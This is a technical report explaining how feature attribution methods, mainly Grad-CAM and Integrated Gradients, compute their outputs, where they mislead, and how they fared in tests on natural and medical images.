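# Grad-CAM, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer: what each attribution method outputs and where each applies

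## What an attribution method does

A feature attribution method explains individual predictions of a trained machine-learning model. It takes the model and one input, and returns a number for each part of that input, meant to measure how much the part mattered to the prediction. Engineers use these numbers to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a watermark in its training images. Scientists hope to use them to discover unknown associations, and doctors or lenders would like to learn from them what to change. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists all of these purposes and doubts that current methods reliably serve any of them.

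The five methods compute attributions in different ways. Grad-CAM marks the regions of an image that raised a classifier's score for a class. Integrated Gradients takes the difference between the model's scores for an input and a reference input, and divides it among the input values. LIME hides or alters random parts of the input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and an average prediction among the features, using a rule from cooperative game theory. GNNExplainer, made for neural networks that take graphs as input, searches for a small set of connections and node attributes that is enough to reproduce the prediction.

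### Features and scores

For attribution, a model is a function that takes in features and returns a score. A bank's model might take one row of a table, whose columns are the features (income 40,000, debt 12,000, age 35), and return the probability that the applicant defaults. An image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and returns one number per class, and the score is the number for the class being explained, such as "dog". In the sentence "the plot was not good", the features are the five words, and the score could be the predicted probability of a negative review. A graph neural network computes a representation of each node in a graph by repeatedly combining messages from its neighbours. It might take a molecule of four atoms (the nodes) joined by three bonds (the edges) and return the molecule's predicted toxicity. The features are then the atoms' attributes, the bonds, or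 both.

An attribution method requires a choice of what counts as one feature. A text model usually turns each word into a long vector of numbers, and a separate attribution for each number would be of little use. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, therefore lets the features of an explanation differ from the inputs of the model. Its features are the presence or absence of a word or of a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring, similar pixels. This choice limits what an explanation can express. For example, a list of patches cannot show that a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned.

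The user must also choose which score to explain. Classifiers usually compute an unbounded number for each class, the logit, and then convert it to a probability. With two classes and a logit z, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Raising the logit from 0 to 2 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 4 to 6 only raises the probability from 0.982 to 0.998. So a feature that adds 2 to the logit can have a large or negligible effect on the probability, depending on the other features. With more classes, softmax exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum of the results, so the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the logit of "cat" fell. An attribution for the dog probability may therefore credit a feature that only lowered the cat logit, while an attribution for the dog logit won't.

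### Two questions about a feature

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as an input changes slightly. With several features, each has its own gradient, computed while the others stay fixed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients, gives a one-variable example in which the score equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 0.5, adding 0.01 to x adds 0.01 to the score, so the gradient is 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0, even though x alone accounts for the score's rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2.

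An attribution method can measure how the score would react to a small change in a feature, or how much of the score the feature's presence accounts for. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that these measures can differ even in a linear model. Its example predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums in two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more in x₂. If the person holds 100,000 dollars in x₁ and 1,000 in x₂, the predicted capital is 115,000 dollars, of which x₁ accounts for 105,000 and x₂ for 10,000. This reverses the ranking by gradient, but both sets of numbers are correct because they measure different things.

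Ancona and colleagues think that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know the effect of a feature's presence. That seems right for "Why did the bank refuse this loan?" but less so for "What would make the bank approve it?"

### What "absent" means

The figure of 10,000 dollars for x₂ came from a comparison with investing nothing. Zero is an obvious way to represent no investment, but most features have no value that represents absence. Every applicant has an age, for example. Leaving the column out is not a simple alternative, because most models need every feature to make a prediction. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that simulate the removal of features, using techniques that range from inserting zeros to retraining the model without the feature. Three techniques matter most for the five methods in this report.

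A baseline is a single reference input that stands for "no information", such as an all-black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates its effect with a score of x₁·x₂ and an input of (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns ½ to each feature, since the score stays at 0 if only one of them changes. With a baseline of (1, 0), it assigns 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs from the baseline. Both results are valid for the same model and prediction because they compare the input with different baselines.

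Background data replace the single reference with a sample of ordinary inputs. The method fills in an absent feature with values from the sample and averages the resulting scores. Suppose the average customer in the sample holds 90,000 dollars in x₁ and 5,000 in x₂. In the linear capital model, the person from before now gets +10,500 for x₁ and −40,000 for x₂. The investment in x₂ contributed +10,000 dollars against a zero baseline, but its attribution is now negative because the attributions measure the difference from the average customer, which totals −29,500 dollars. Filling in columns separately can also create rows that never occur, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Sarpong and Commey note that the model's output on such inputs is extrapolation.

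Masking hides part of the input and keeps the rest. LIME greys out superpixels or drops words. GNNExplainer puts a weight between 0 and 1 on each edge, which reduces or blocks the messages along that edge. Masking can still require a reference value, since a hidden patch of an image must have some colour. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) lists the usual fillings as black, a random colour, noise and a blurred copy, and observes that ignoring part of a picture is easy for a person but much harder for a vision model.

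No way of filling in missing features is reliably neutral. With a black baseline, a black car's pixels already equal the "missing" value, so Integrated Gradients assigns them nothing however much they matter (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). The problem is worse in medical images. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes pressure recordings of the oesophagus in which disease appears as missing pressure. An all-zero baseline matches the diseased region, so the attribution leaves that region out. Using a generated healthy version of the same recording as the baseline gave more faithful attributions on three medical datasets, but it requires a second model that can produce convincing healthy recordings.

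### Local explanations and access to the model

All five methods give local explanations, which explain a single prediction. A global explanation describes the whole model. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, a global method would give age one importance for all patients, while a local method would give it a separate value for each patient. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature that matters globally may not matter for a given prediction, and vice versa. To give some sense of the whole model, they select a small set of representative predictions and show the local explanation of each.

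Ancona and colleagues use "local attribution" for the effect of a small change and "global attribution" for the contribution of a feature's presence, though both concern a single prediction. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the terms the same way and notes that other authors use them differently.

Methods also differ in the access they need to the model. A model-agnostic method only needs to feed in inputs and read the outputs, so it works on a random forest, a neural network or a model that a company hosts behind a web service. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP are model-agnostic, but they have to run the model many times. Integrated Gradients needs the gradient of the score with respect to the input. Grad-CAM needs gradients and activations from a layer inside the network, and GNNExplainer uses gradients to find its mask. Gradient-based methods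 don't work on decision trees, because a tree's output changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Numbers, pictures and faithfulness

An attribution method outputs an array, a list or a mask. Papers usually show a picture made from this output, and making the picture involves further choices. Grad-CAM, for instance, returns a grid the size of an internal layer. According to *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of the attribution software library Captum, users commonly enlarge this grid to the size of the image and overlay it. The enlarged grid looks smooth but has no more detail than the original.

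Plotting attributions as a picture often removes their signs. If the plotting code takes absolute values, a pixel with an attribution of −4, which counted against the class, looks the same as one with +4, which counted for it. If the code drops negative values, the −4 isn't shown at all. Rescaling each picture to its own maximum makes an array whose largest entry is 0.001 look as bright as one whose largest entry is 10. These steps can change a picture a lot, and Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report all of them.

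Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model computes, which can differ from what looks plausible to a person. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words make no sense as reasons for the classification, but they fit the data, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The implausible explanation showed that the model was bad despite its high accuracy. An attribution can also look plausible without being faithful, as when a heatmap covers a tumour although the model relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the image.

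Faithfulness is hard to measure because there is no ground truth for the correct explanation, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes. An attribution may look odd because of a fault in the model or in the method, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could reliably distinguish the two.

### Causes, advice and algorithms

Even a perfectly faithful attribution is a statement about the model, and people regularly read it as something else.

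An attribution isn't evidence that a feature causes the outcome in the world. Haufe and colleagues give an example in which a measurement X₁ equals Y − X₂, where Y is the quantity to predict and X₂ is interference unrelated to Y. The best model adds X₁ and X₂ and recovers Y exactly. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, then X₁ is −2, and against a baseline of zero the contributions are −2 for X₁ and +3 for X₂. The larger contribution comes from X₂, which carries no information about Y. In a more realistic example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading, and age receives an attribution. Haufe and colleagues report that LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give attributions to such variables, and they conclude that these methods can't be relied on for diagnosing models either. That conclusion goes further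 than the example requires, because the model's formula does contain X₂ and would fail without it. The +3 is a fair description of the formula, though a bad guide to what Y depends on. *FADO* (2026) makes the same distinction between predictive attribution, which concerns the features a model uses, and causal attribution, which concerns the features to intervene on.

An attribution also isn't advice on what to change, even for someone who only wants to move the model's score. Suppose the score is x·(3 − x), the input is 2 and the baseline is 0. The score rises from 0 to 2, so any method whose attributions add up to that difference must give x an attribution of +2. But the score is already falling at x = 2, and raising x to 3 brings it back to 0. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version for a class of methods that includes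 SHAP and Integrated Gradients. If the model could be any of a moderately rich class, such as ordinary neural networks, a user of these attributions can't be sure of beating random guessing about whether increasing a feature raises or lowers the score. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often real models cause trouble, but the paper also reports failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. It suggests changing the feature and running the model again. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) shows that for some continuous models no attribution method can both point to a useful change and vary continuously with the input. Changing the score also may not change the outcome it predicts. For example, treating a symptom may lower a predicted risk without affecting the disease.

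An attribution doesn't describe the algorithm inside the network. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if they compute that output differently. For example, one network might compute the absolute value of x by taking the larger of x and −x, and another by adding the positive parts of both. Integrated Gradients gives both networks the same attributions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to distinguish such algorithms by studying the circuits inside networks. Grad-CAM uses an internal layer, so its map may differ between two equivalent networks, but the map still only shows locations in the image.

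## Grad-CAM: a coarse heatmap from a convolutional network

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) takes an image classifier and a class, and returns a small grid of numbers marking the regions of the image that raised the score for that class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each place. Later layers apply filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so they can respond to more complex things, such as a dog's ear. The grids shrink but still show roughly where each response came from. Many networks end in fully connected layers, which mix all the cells together and lose the positions. Grad-CAM therefore usually works on the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found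 that the earlier the layer they used, the less well the heatmap located objects.

### From gradients to a grid

The calculation starts from the score y of the chosen class before the softmax. One backward pass through the upper layers gives the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map in the chosen layer. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each feature map Aₖ, which leaves one weight per map:

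αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here i and j run over the rows and columns, and Z is the number of cells. A positive weight means that stronger responses of filter k would raise the class score, on average over the grid. The method then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose the class is "dog" and the layer has only two feature maps. The first responds to fur, has the values [[0, 3], [1, 0]] and gets the weight 0.5. The second responds to wheels, has the values [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and gets the weight −1. The weighted sum is [[−2, 1.5], [0.5, −1]]. Grad-CAM sets the negative values to zero, so the heatmap is [[0, 1.5], [0.5, 0]], which highlights the two places with fur and leaves out the two with wheels.

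Setting negative values to zero removes evidence against the class, which in a photograph often comes from other objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues skipped this step, their error rate in locating ImageNet objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. But the step also means that a zero in the heatmap can mark either a region that had no effect or one that counted against the class.

For VGG-16, a widely used image classifier from 2014, the raw output is a 14 by 14 grid of non-negative numbers. When the grid is enlarged to fit a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, though the activations in the cell depend on a much larger window of the image. The heatmap can miss thin objects at this resolution. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph in which it misses the bicycles, and suggest the low resolution as the reason.

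Software may skip some of these steps. According to Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation, the library's version of Grad-CAM returns signed values by default, and a user who wants to set negative values to zero, as in the original method, has to turn on the relu_attributions option. The output has the size of the layer, which is 8 by 8 for a 32 by 32 image in the documentation's example. The function doesn't rescale the values, and enlarging the output takes a separate function call. Captum computes attributions for whatever output the model returns. The example network returns class probabilities, so a user who wants to explain the score before the softmax must supply a model that returns that score.

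Researchers usually add the remaining steps themselves. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), a comparison of brain tumour classifiers, rescaled the values in each map to the same range and enlarged the map to 224 by 224 pixels.

Grad-CAM works on any output with a gradient, not just a class score. The output could be the log-probability of a caption or of an answer to a question about a picture. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a visual question-answering model what colour a fire hydrant was. The heatmap for the answer "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part, and the one for "yellow" covered its yellow cap.

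### Where averaging the gradients misleads

Grad-CAM generalizes class activation mapping (CAM), an earlier method by Zhou and colleagues. CAM works only on networks that average each of the last feature maps into one number (global average pooling) and compute each class score as a weighted sum of these averages plus a constant bias. It uses the weights of that sum to combine the feature maps. In such a network, the gradient of a class score is the same at every cell of a feature map, because each cell contributes equally to the average. Averaging the gradients therefore loses no information, and before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, its map equals CAM's up to a constant factor.

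Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that in these networks the CAM map, summed over all cells, is proportional to the class score minus the bias. With Grad-CAM's scaling the two are equal, so the signed grid that Captum returns by default splits this score among the cells. Setting negative values to zero destroys this property and can also remove information that users want to see. In *Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a study of prostate cancer classifiers, a pathologist reviewed CAM maps with their negative values kept for 87 tissue slides, and found that they picked out patterns of both non-cancerous and cancerous tissue.

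In other networks the gradient can differ from cell to cell, and averaging discards these differences. For example, a network might apply a single linear layer to its last feature maps, with a separate weight for every cell. If one feature map is [[0, 4], [0, 0]] and its gradient is [[2, 0], [0, 0]], the average gradient is 0.5, so the feature map contributes [[0, 2], [0, 0]] to the heatmap. Grad-CAM highlights the upper right cell even though the gradient there is zero. The network multiplies the 4 by zero, so its value doesn't affect the score.

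Averaging the gradient can also hide a place that contributed to the score. If the feature map is [[3, 0], [0, 1]] and the gradient is [[1, 0], [0, −1]], the average gradient is zero, so the map adds nothing to the heatmap. Yet its upper left cell added 3 to the score and its lower right cell subtracted 1.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed a remedy. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the feature maps:

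H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

For the two feature maps above, it gives all zeros and [[3, 0], [0, −1]]. If the network ends in a single linear layer and the user picks the last convolutional layer, the network computes the score by adding up these products, so HiResCAM shows exactly how much each cell contributed. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers after its last convolution, so neither method is guaranteed to show each cell's contribution accurately.

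The criticism applies to fewer networks than the paper's title suggests. Draelos and Carin list three popular families, ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, among the networks that end in global average pooling, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical results. For their experiments, they had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling. They measured the distance between each map and the locations the model used, on photographs of 20 kinds of object. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 depending on the kind of object. HiResCAM's was always 0, which follows from their proof, so the experiment only measures how far Grad-CAM departs from the exact answer.

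The comparison of how the maps look is more informative. On the ResNet variant, 42 online raters compared 250 pairs of heatmaps. For most kinds of object, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM map bigger and 14% the HiResCAM map. Grad-CAM also overlapped the objects' true outlines slightly better. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the map and the outline share divided by the total area they cover together. It averaged 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet variant, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet variant. So the less exact method produced the maps that people would probably prefer. The difference could be serious in chest CT scans, where HiResCAM highlighted the lungs for two lung abnormalities, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body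 wall.

One possible defence of Grad-CAM is that its heatmap shows where the features that matter for the class occur, not how much each place added to the score. This fits Selvaraju and colleagues' description of the weight αₖ as the importance of a whole feature map for the class. On this reading, the 4 in the example is a strong response from a filter that matters to the class somewhere in the grid. Such a map is coherent and helps in finding objects. But most people look at a heatmap to learn which places the model used, and for that HiResCAM is the better choice wherever the two methods differ and the network ends in one linear layer.

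Grad-CAM can do badly when an image contains several instances of the same thing, such as many tumour sites on one slide. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), Grad-CAM++ computes a separate weight for each position from the positive gradients and higher-order derivatives, and covers multiple instances better. Its output is still coarse, and it is more sensitive to noisy gradients in deep networks.

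### The original tests

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested how well the heatmaps locate objects. In the ImageNet localization task, a system must name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it, and an answer counts only if both are right. They kept the parts of the heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. With VGG-16, Grad-CAM's error was 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM and 61.12% for a method that uses pixel-level gradients.

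Grad-CAM's narrow lead over CAM is due to classification. CAM requires replacing VGG-16's fully connected layers with average pooling and retraining the network, which raised its classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. Among the images each network classified correctly, CAM's box was right in about 64% of cases and Grad-CAM's in about 62%. With five guesses allowed, CAM had the lower localization error, 45.14% against 46.41%. The test therefore shows that Grad-CAM has the advantage of locating objects about as well as CAM without changes to the network, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM's maps are better.

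The pointing game checks whether the brightest point of a heatmap lies on the object. Selvaraju and colleagues made the test harder by producing a heatmap for each of the network's top five predictions. If a predicted object was absent from the image, a method scored a hit only when the heatmap's maximum stayed below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored a hit in 70.58% of cases, compared with 60.30% for a competing method, contrastive marginal winning probability.

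Draelos and Carin stress that a heatmap can highlight the object without being faithful to the model, since a classifier might recognize trains by their tracks. Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness in the original Grad-CAM work by covering patches of 2,510 images, recording how much the class score changed, and comparing the results with the heatmaps. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and between 0.168 and 0.220 for the alternatives. Even Grad-CAM's correlation is weak, and covering patches is itself an imperfect reference.

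The Grad-CAM researchers also used the heatmaps to find a fault in a classifier. They trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from an image search engine. It did well on held-out images from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. The heatmaps covered faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the model was using gender. The training images supported this, since 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the total number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%, and the heatmaps in their examples covered white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves instead. Counting the men and women in the training set would also have revealed the imbalance, but only if someone had thought to check gender.

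Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, in ways a person couldn't see, until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" one of about 10⁻¹⁶. The heatmap for "tiger cat" still covered the cat. They count this as robustness. It also means, though they don't point this out, that a sensible-looking heatmap is no evidence that the model predicts the class, so a reader needs to see the score next to the picture.

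### Adding detail: Guided Grad-CAM

A 14 by 14 heatmap can show that the cat mattered but is too coarse to show whether its stripes did. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by combining the heatmap with guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel. On the way back through the network, guided backpropagation discards negative gradients and passes the rest only through units that were active. The result shows fine edges but looks almost the same for every class. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image and multiplies it by this result pixel by pixel. For "tiger cat", the full-resolution output shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog next to it.

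Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online raters visualizations of photographs that each contained exactly two labelled kinds of object, and asked which of the two each visualization depicted. The raters were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would give 50%, so guided backpropagation alone did not help them. In another test, 54 raters saw explanations from a more accurate and a less accurate network when both had predicted correctly. They rated the more accurate network as more reliable, by 1.27 points on a scale from −2 to 2 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

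The sharp detail in Guided Grad-CAM images may only reflect edges in the photograph. Draelos and Carin cite findings that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, and that Guided Grad-CAM, unlike plain Grad-CAM, gives convincing pictures even for networks with randomized weights.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers lack the usual convolutional feature maps. They cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combine information across tokens through layers of attention. Many also add a class token, which collects information for the classifier and doesn't correspond to any patch.

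The adaptation treats each position in the tokens' lists as a feature map. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025) describes it in the same steps as the original. The method leaves out the class token, averages the gradient over all patch tokens to get one weight per position, uses these weights to sum the values in each patch's list, and sets negative results to zero. This gives one number per patch, and placing the numbers in patch order restores a grid. A 320 by 320 pixel image with 16 by 16 pixel patches yields a 20 by 20 grid.

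Choosing the layer takes more care in a transformer than in a convolutional network. That study uses the output of the last linear layer in the last transformer block. If the classifier uses only the class token, the patch tokens at that layer can't affect the score, so their gradients are zero and the map is blank. The layer works only if the classifier also uses the patch tokens, for instance by averaging them. Chapagai and colleagues, whose classifier uses the class token, avoid the problem by taking the patch tokens just before the last attention layer. Even there, earlier attention layers have mixed information between patches, so the information stored in a bright patch may have come from other parts of the image.

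Swin, a transformer that keeps its patches in a grid, stores the dimensions of its output in a different order from a convolutional network, so the brain tumour comparison had to rearrange them before applying Grad-CAM. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, audited 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers and found that the papers often don't state which layer they used, which output they differentiated or how they turned tokens back into a grid. "Grad-CAM" on a transformer therefore refers to a family of methods, and a reader can't compare or reproduce heatmaps from papers that leave these choices out.

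### Heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

Medical images allow a direct comparison with experts, because radiologists can outline the abnormality that a classifier should detect. Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from one American hospital. Then, for 520 findings that radiologists had outlined in images from another hospital, they checked whether the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the outline. It did for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer. When other radiologists were asked to mark the most representative point, their mark fell inside the outline in 88.8% of cases.

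DenseNet-121's misses occurred either because the network used evidence outside the outlined area or because the grid, with 10 by 10 cells for the whole X-ray, was too coarse. The averaging of gradients can't explain them, because the network ends in global average pooling, which makes Grad-CAM exact except for setting negative values to zero. The results by type of finding suggest that size and shape matter. DenseNet-121's map hit an enlarged heart in 96.4% of cases at the hospital where it was trained, but hit pleural thickening, a thin rim along the lung, in only 5.3% of cases at a third site in Vietnam. *CLARiTy* (2025), which presents a transformer for chest X-rays, also observes that Grad-CAM's heatmaps are often large and regular in shape, which makes them imprecise for irregular or multiple lesions.

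Chapagai and colleagues mainly asked whether a heatmap can warn that a prediction is wrong. Such a warning would have been useful, because about half or more of the models' reported findings were false positives. They computed how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, then measured how well this figure separated correct reports from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DenseNet-121's heatmaps scored 0.484 at the original hospital, while the model's own confidence scored 0.646. Combining the two improved on confidence alone by a negligible amount at most, and in Vietnam it did worse. Their explanation is that a confident false positive, like a correct report, rests on strong evidence in the chest.

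Concentration on the chest is a crude measure of a heatmap. A radiologist might notice that the heatmap covers the wrong part of a lung, but Chapagai and colleagues didn't test this. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists' accuracy on 912 CT images rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with heatmaps. But each radiologist read the images first without the heatmaps and then with them, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same images twice.

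That study also reports an average intersection over union of 0.72 between the heatmaps and the radiologists' outlines. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* reports only 0.08, which it calls "partial but clinically relevant localization". An overlap that small hardly supports the paper's claim that its heatmaps give compelling evidence of legitimate disease patterns.

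Such figures mean little without a comparison. *AtomEx* (2026) tests several attribution methods on a vision transformer for chest X-rays and compares them with a box in the centre of the image, which ignores the model. For fluid around the lungs, Grad-CAM and three methods made for transformers scored between 0.21 and 0.25, at least two and a half times the box's score. For fluid inside the lungs, a more widespread finding, the box scored 0.235, and AtomEx's own method, at 0.251, did not clearly beat it. Grad-CAM was 0.07 to 0.09 higher. It also did about as well as the transformer-specific methods there, so its poor result on the transformer of Chapagai and colleagues may not hold for transformers in general.

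## Integrated Gradients: a signed number for every input value

Integrated Gradients gives an attribution to every input value, such as the red intensity of one pixel, so its output is much finer than Grad-CAM's grid. Sundararajan and colleagues designed it to handle scores that level off, where the plain gradient fails. In their example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the score rises until x = 1 and then stays flat. ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. An older method multiplies the gradient by the input. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so this method gives x an attribution of zero, although the score is 1 there and 0 at the baseline x = 0.

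The scores of image classifiers flatten out in a similar way. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, gradually turned a baseline image into a photograph and recorded the output of Inception V4, a convolutional network. The score for the correct class rose early and then barely changed, so the gradient at the finished photograph gives little information about how the score rose.

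### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients computes the gradient at many points between the baseline and the input. In the example, x = 2α as α runs from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the total change in x (2) gives an attribution of 1, equal to the rise in the score.

With several features, all of them move from baseline to input together, in a straight line. For a score F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

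IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Software approximates the integral by a sum over m steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, with k running from 1 to m

With five steps, the example uses the gradient at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so the attribution is 2 · 0.4 = 0.8. With 25 steps, it is 0.96.

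The exact attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Users can therefore check the approximation by comparing the computed sum with the difference in scores. In the example the gap is 0.2 with five steps and 0.04 with 25. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation gives a default of 50 steps, with a more refined rule (Gauss–Legendre) for placing and weighting the points. The check covers only the total, so it misses errors that cancel out, such as when one feature's attribution is too high and another's is too low by the same amount.

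### From the array to a picture

The raw output has the same shape as the input. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, Captum returns 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers, which can be positive or negative. It can also return the completeness gap, one number per example. Another option skips the multiplication by xᵢ − x′ᵢ and returns average gradients, which are rates of change whose sum has no particular meaning.

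Showing attributions as an image requires one number per pixel, so users normally add up the attributions for the three colour channels. This preserves the total but hides cancellation. A pixel with +0.4 for red and −0.4 for blue gets a sum of 0, the same as a pixel that had no effect. The same happens in text models, which represent each word by a vector of numbers. Adding up the attributions over the vector gives a correct figure for the whole word, but a word with large opposing effects can look irrelevant. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the absolute value of each pixel's sum, capped at the 99th percentile, so their images also lose the sign of every sum and the size of the largest ones.

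Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, from photographs of the retina. The attributions were concentrated on a few pixels that seemed to be lesions, and were negative inside the lesions and positive around their edges. The researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion. A plot of absolute values would have hidden this difference in sign. They show only one retinal image, so the example is more an illustration of what the method can reveal than a finding about the network.

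The work on molecules is more convincing. The networks predict whether a molecule will act on a target such as a protein, using features of each atom and of each pair of atoms. In one molecule, the pairs joined by a bond accounted for 46% of the score and all other pairs for −3%. Completeness allows attributions to be read as shares of the score, provided the score at the baseline is near zero.

In a second network, several atoms of the same molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers found that the architecture didn't fully combine the features of atoms and atom pairs, so any two atoms of the same type, with the same number of bonds of each type, contributed identically. The odd attributions were faithful to the network, and they led the researchers to a fault they could confirm independently.

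### The axioms and the claim of uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method mainly with axioms, because they didn't trust any empirical test to separate a bad method from a bad model. Besides completeness, they ask for these properties:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. A companion axiom, often called dummy, gives zero to any feature that never affects the score.
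- Implementation invariance: equivalent networks get the same attributions.
- Linearity: if a model's score is a weighted sum of two other models' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the score, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation violate sensitivity. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass the score back through the network using rules specific to each method, violate implementation invariance.

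Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the formula in economics in 1974 as a way to share costs. For example, several towns might build a water system whose cost depends on how much water each town needs. The method increases all the demands from zero in proportion and averages the cost of one extra unit for each town along the way. Each town pays this average times its demand. Integrated Gradients treats features as the towns and the score as the cost.

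Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that only Integrated Gradients satisfies the axioms. They started with path methods, which add up gradients along a path on which no feature's value reverses direction. They cited a theorem by Eric Friedman, also from the cost-sharing literature, to argue that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths can also satisfy the axioms. Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, are such an average.

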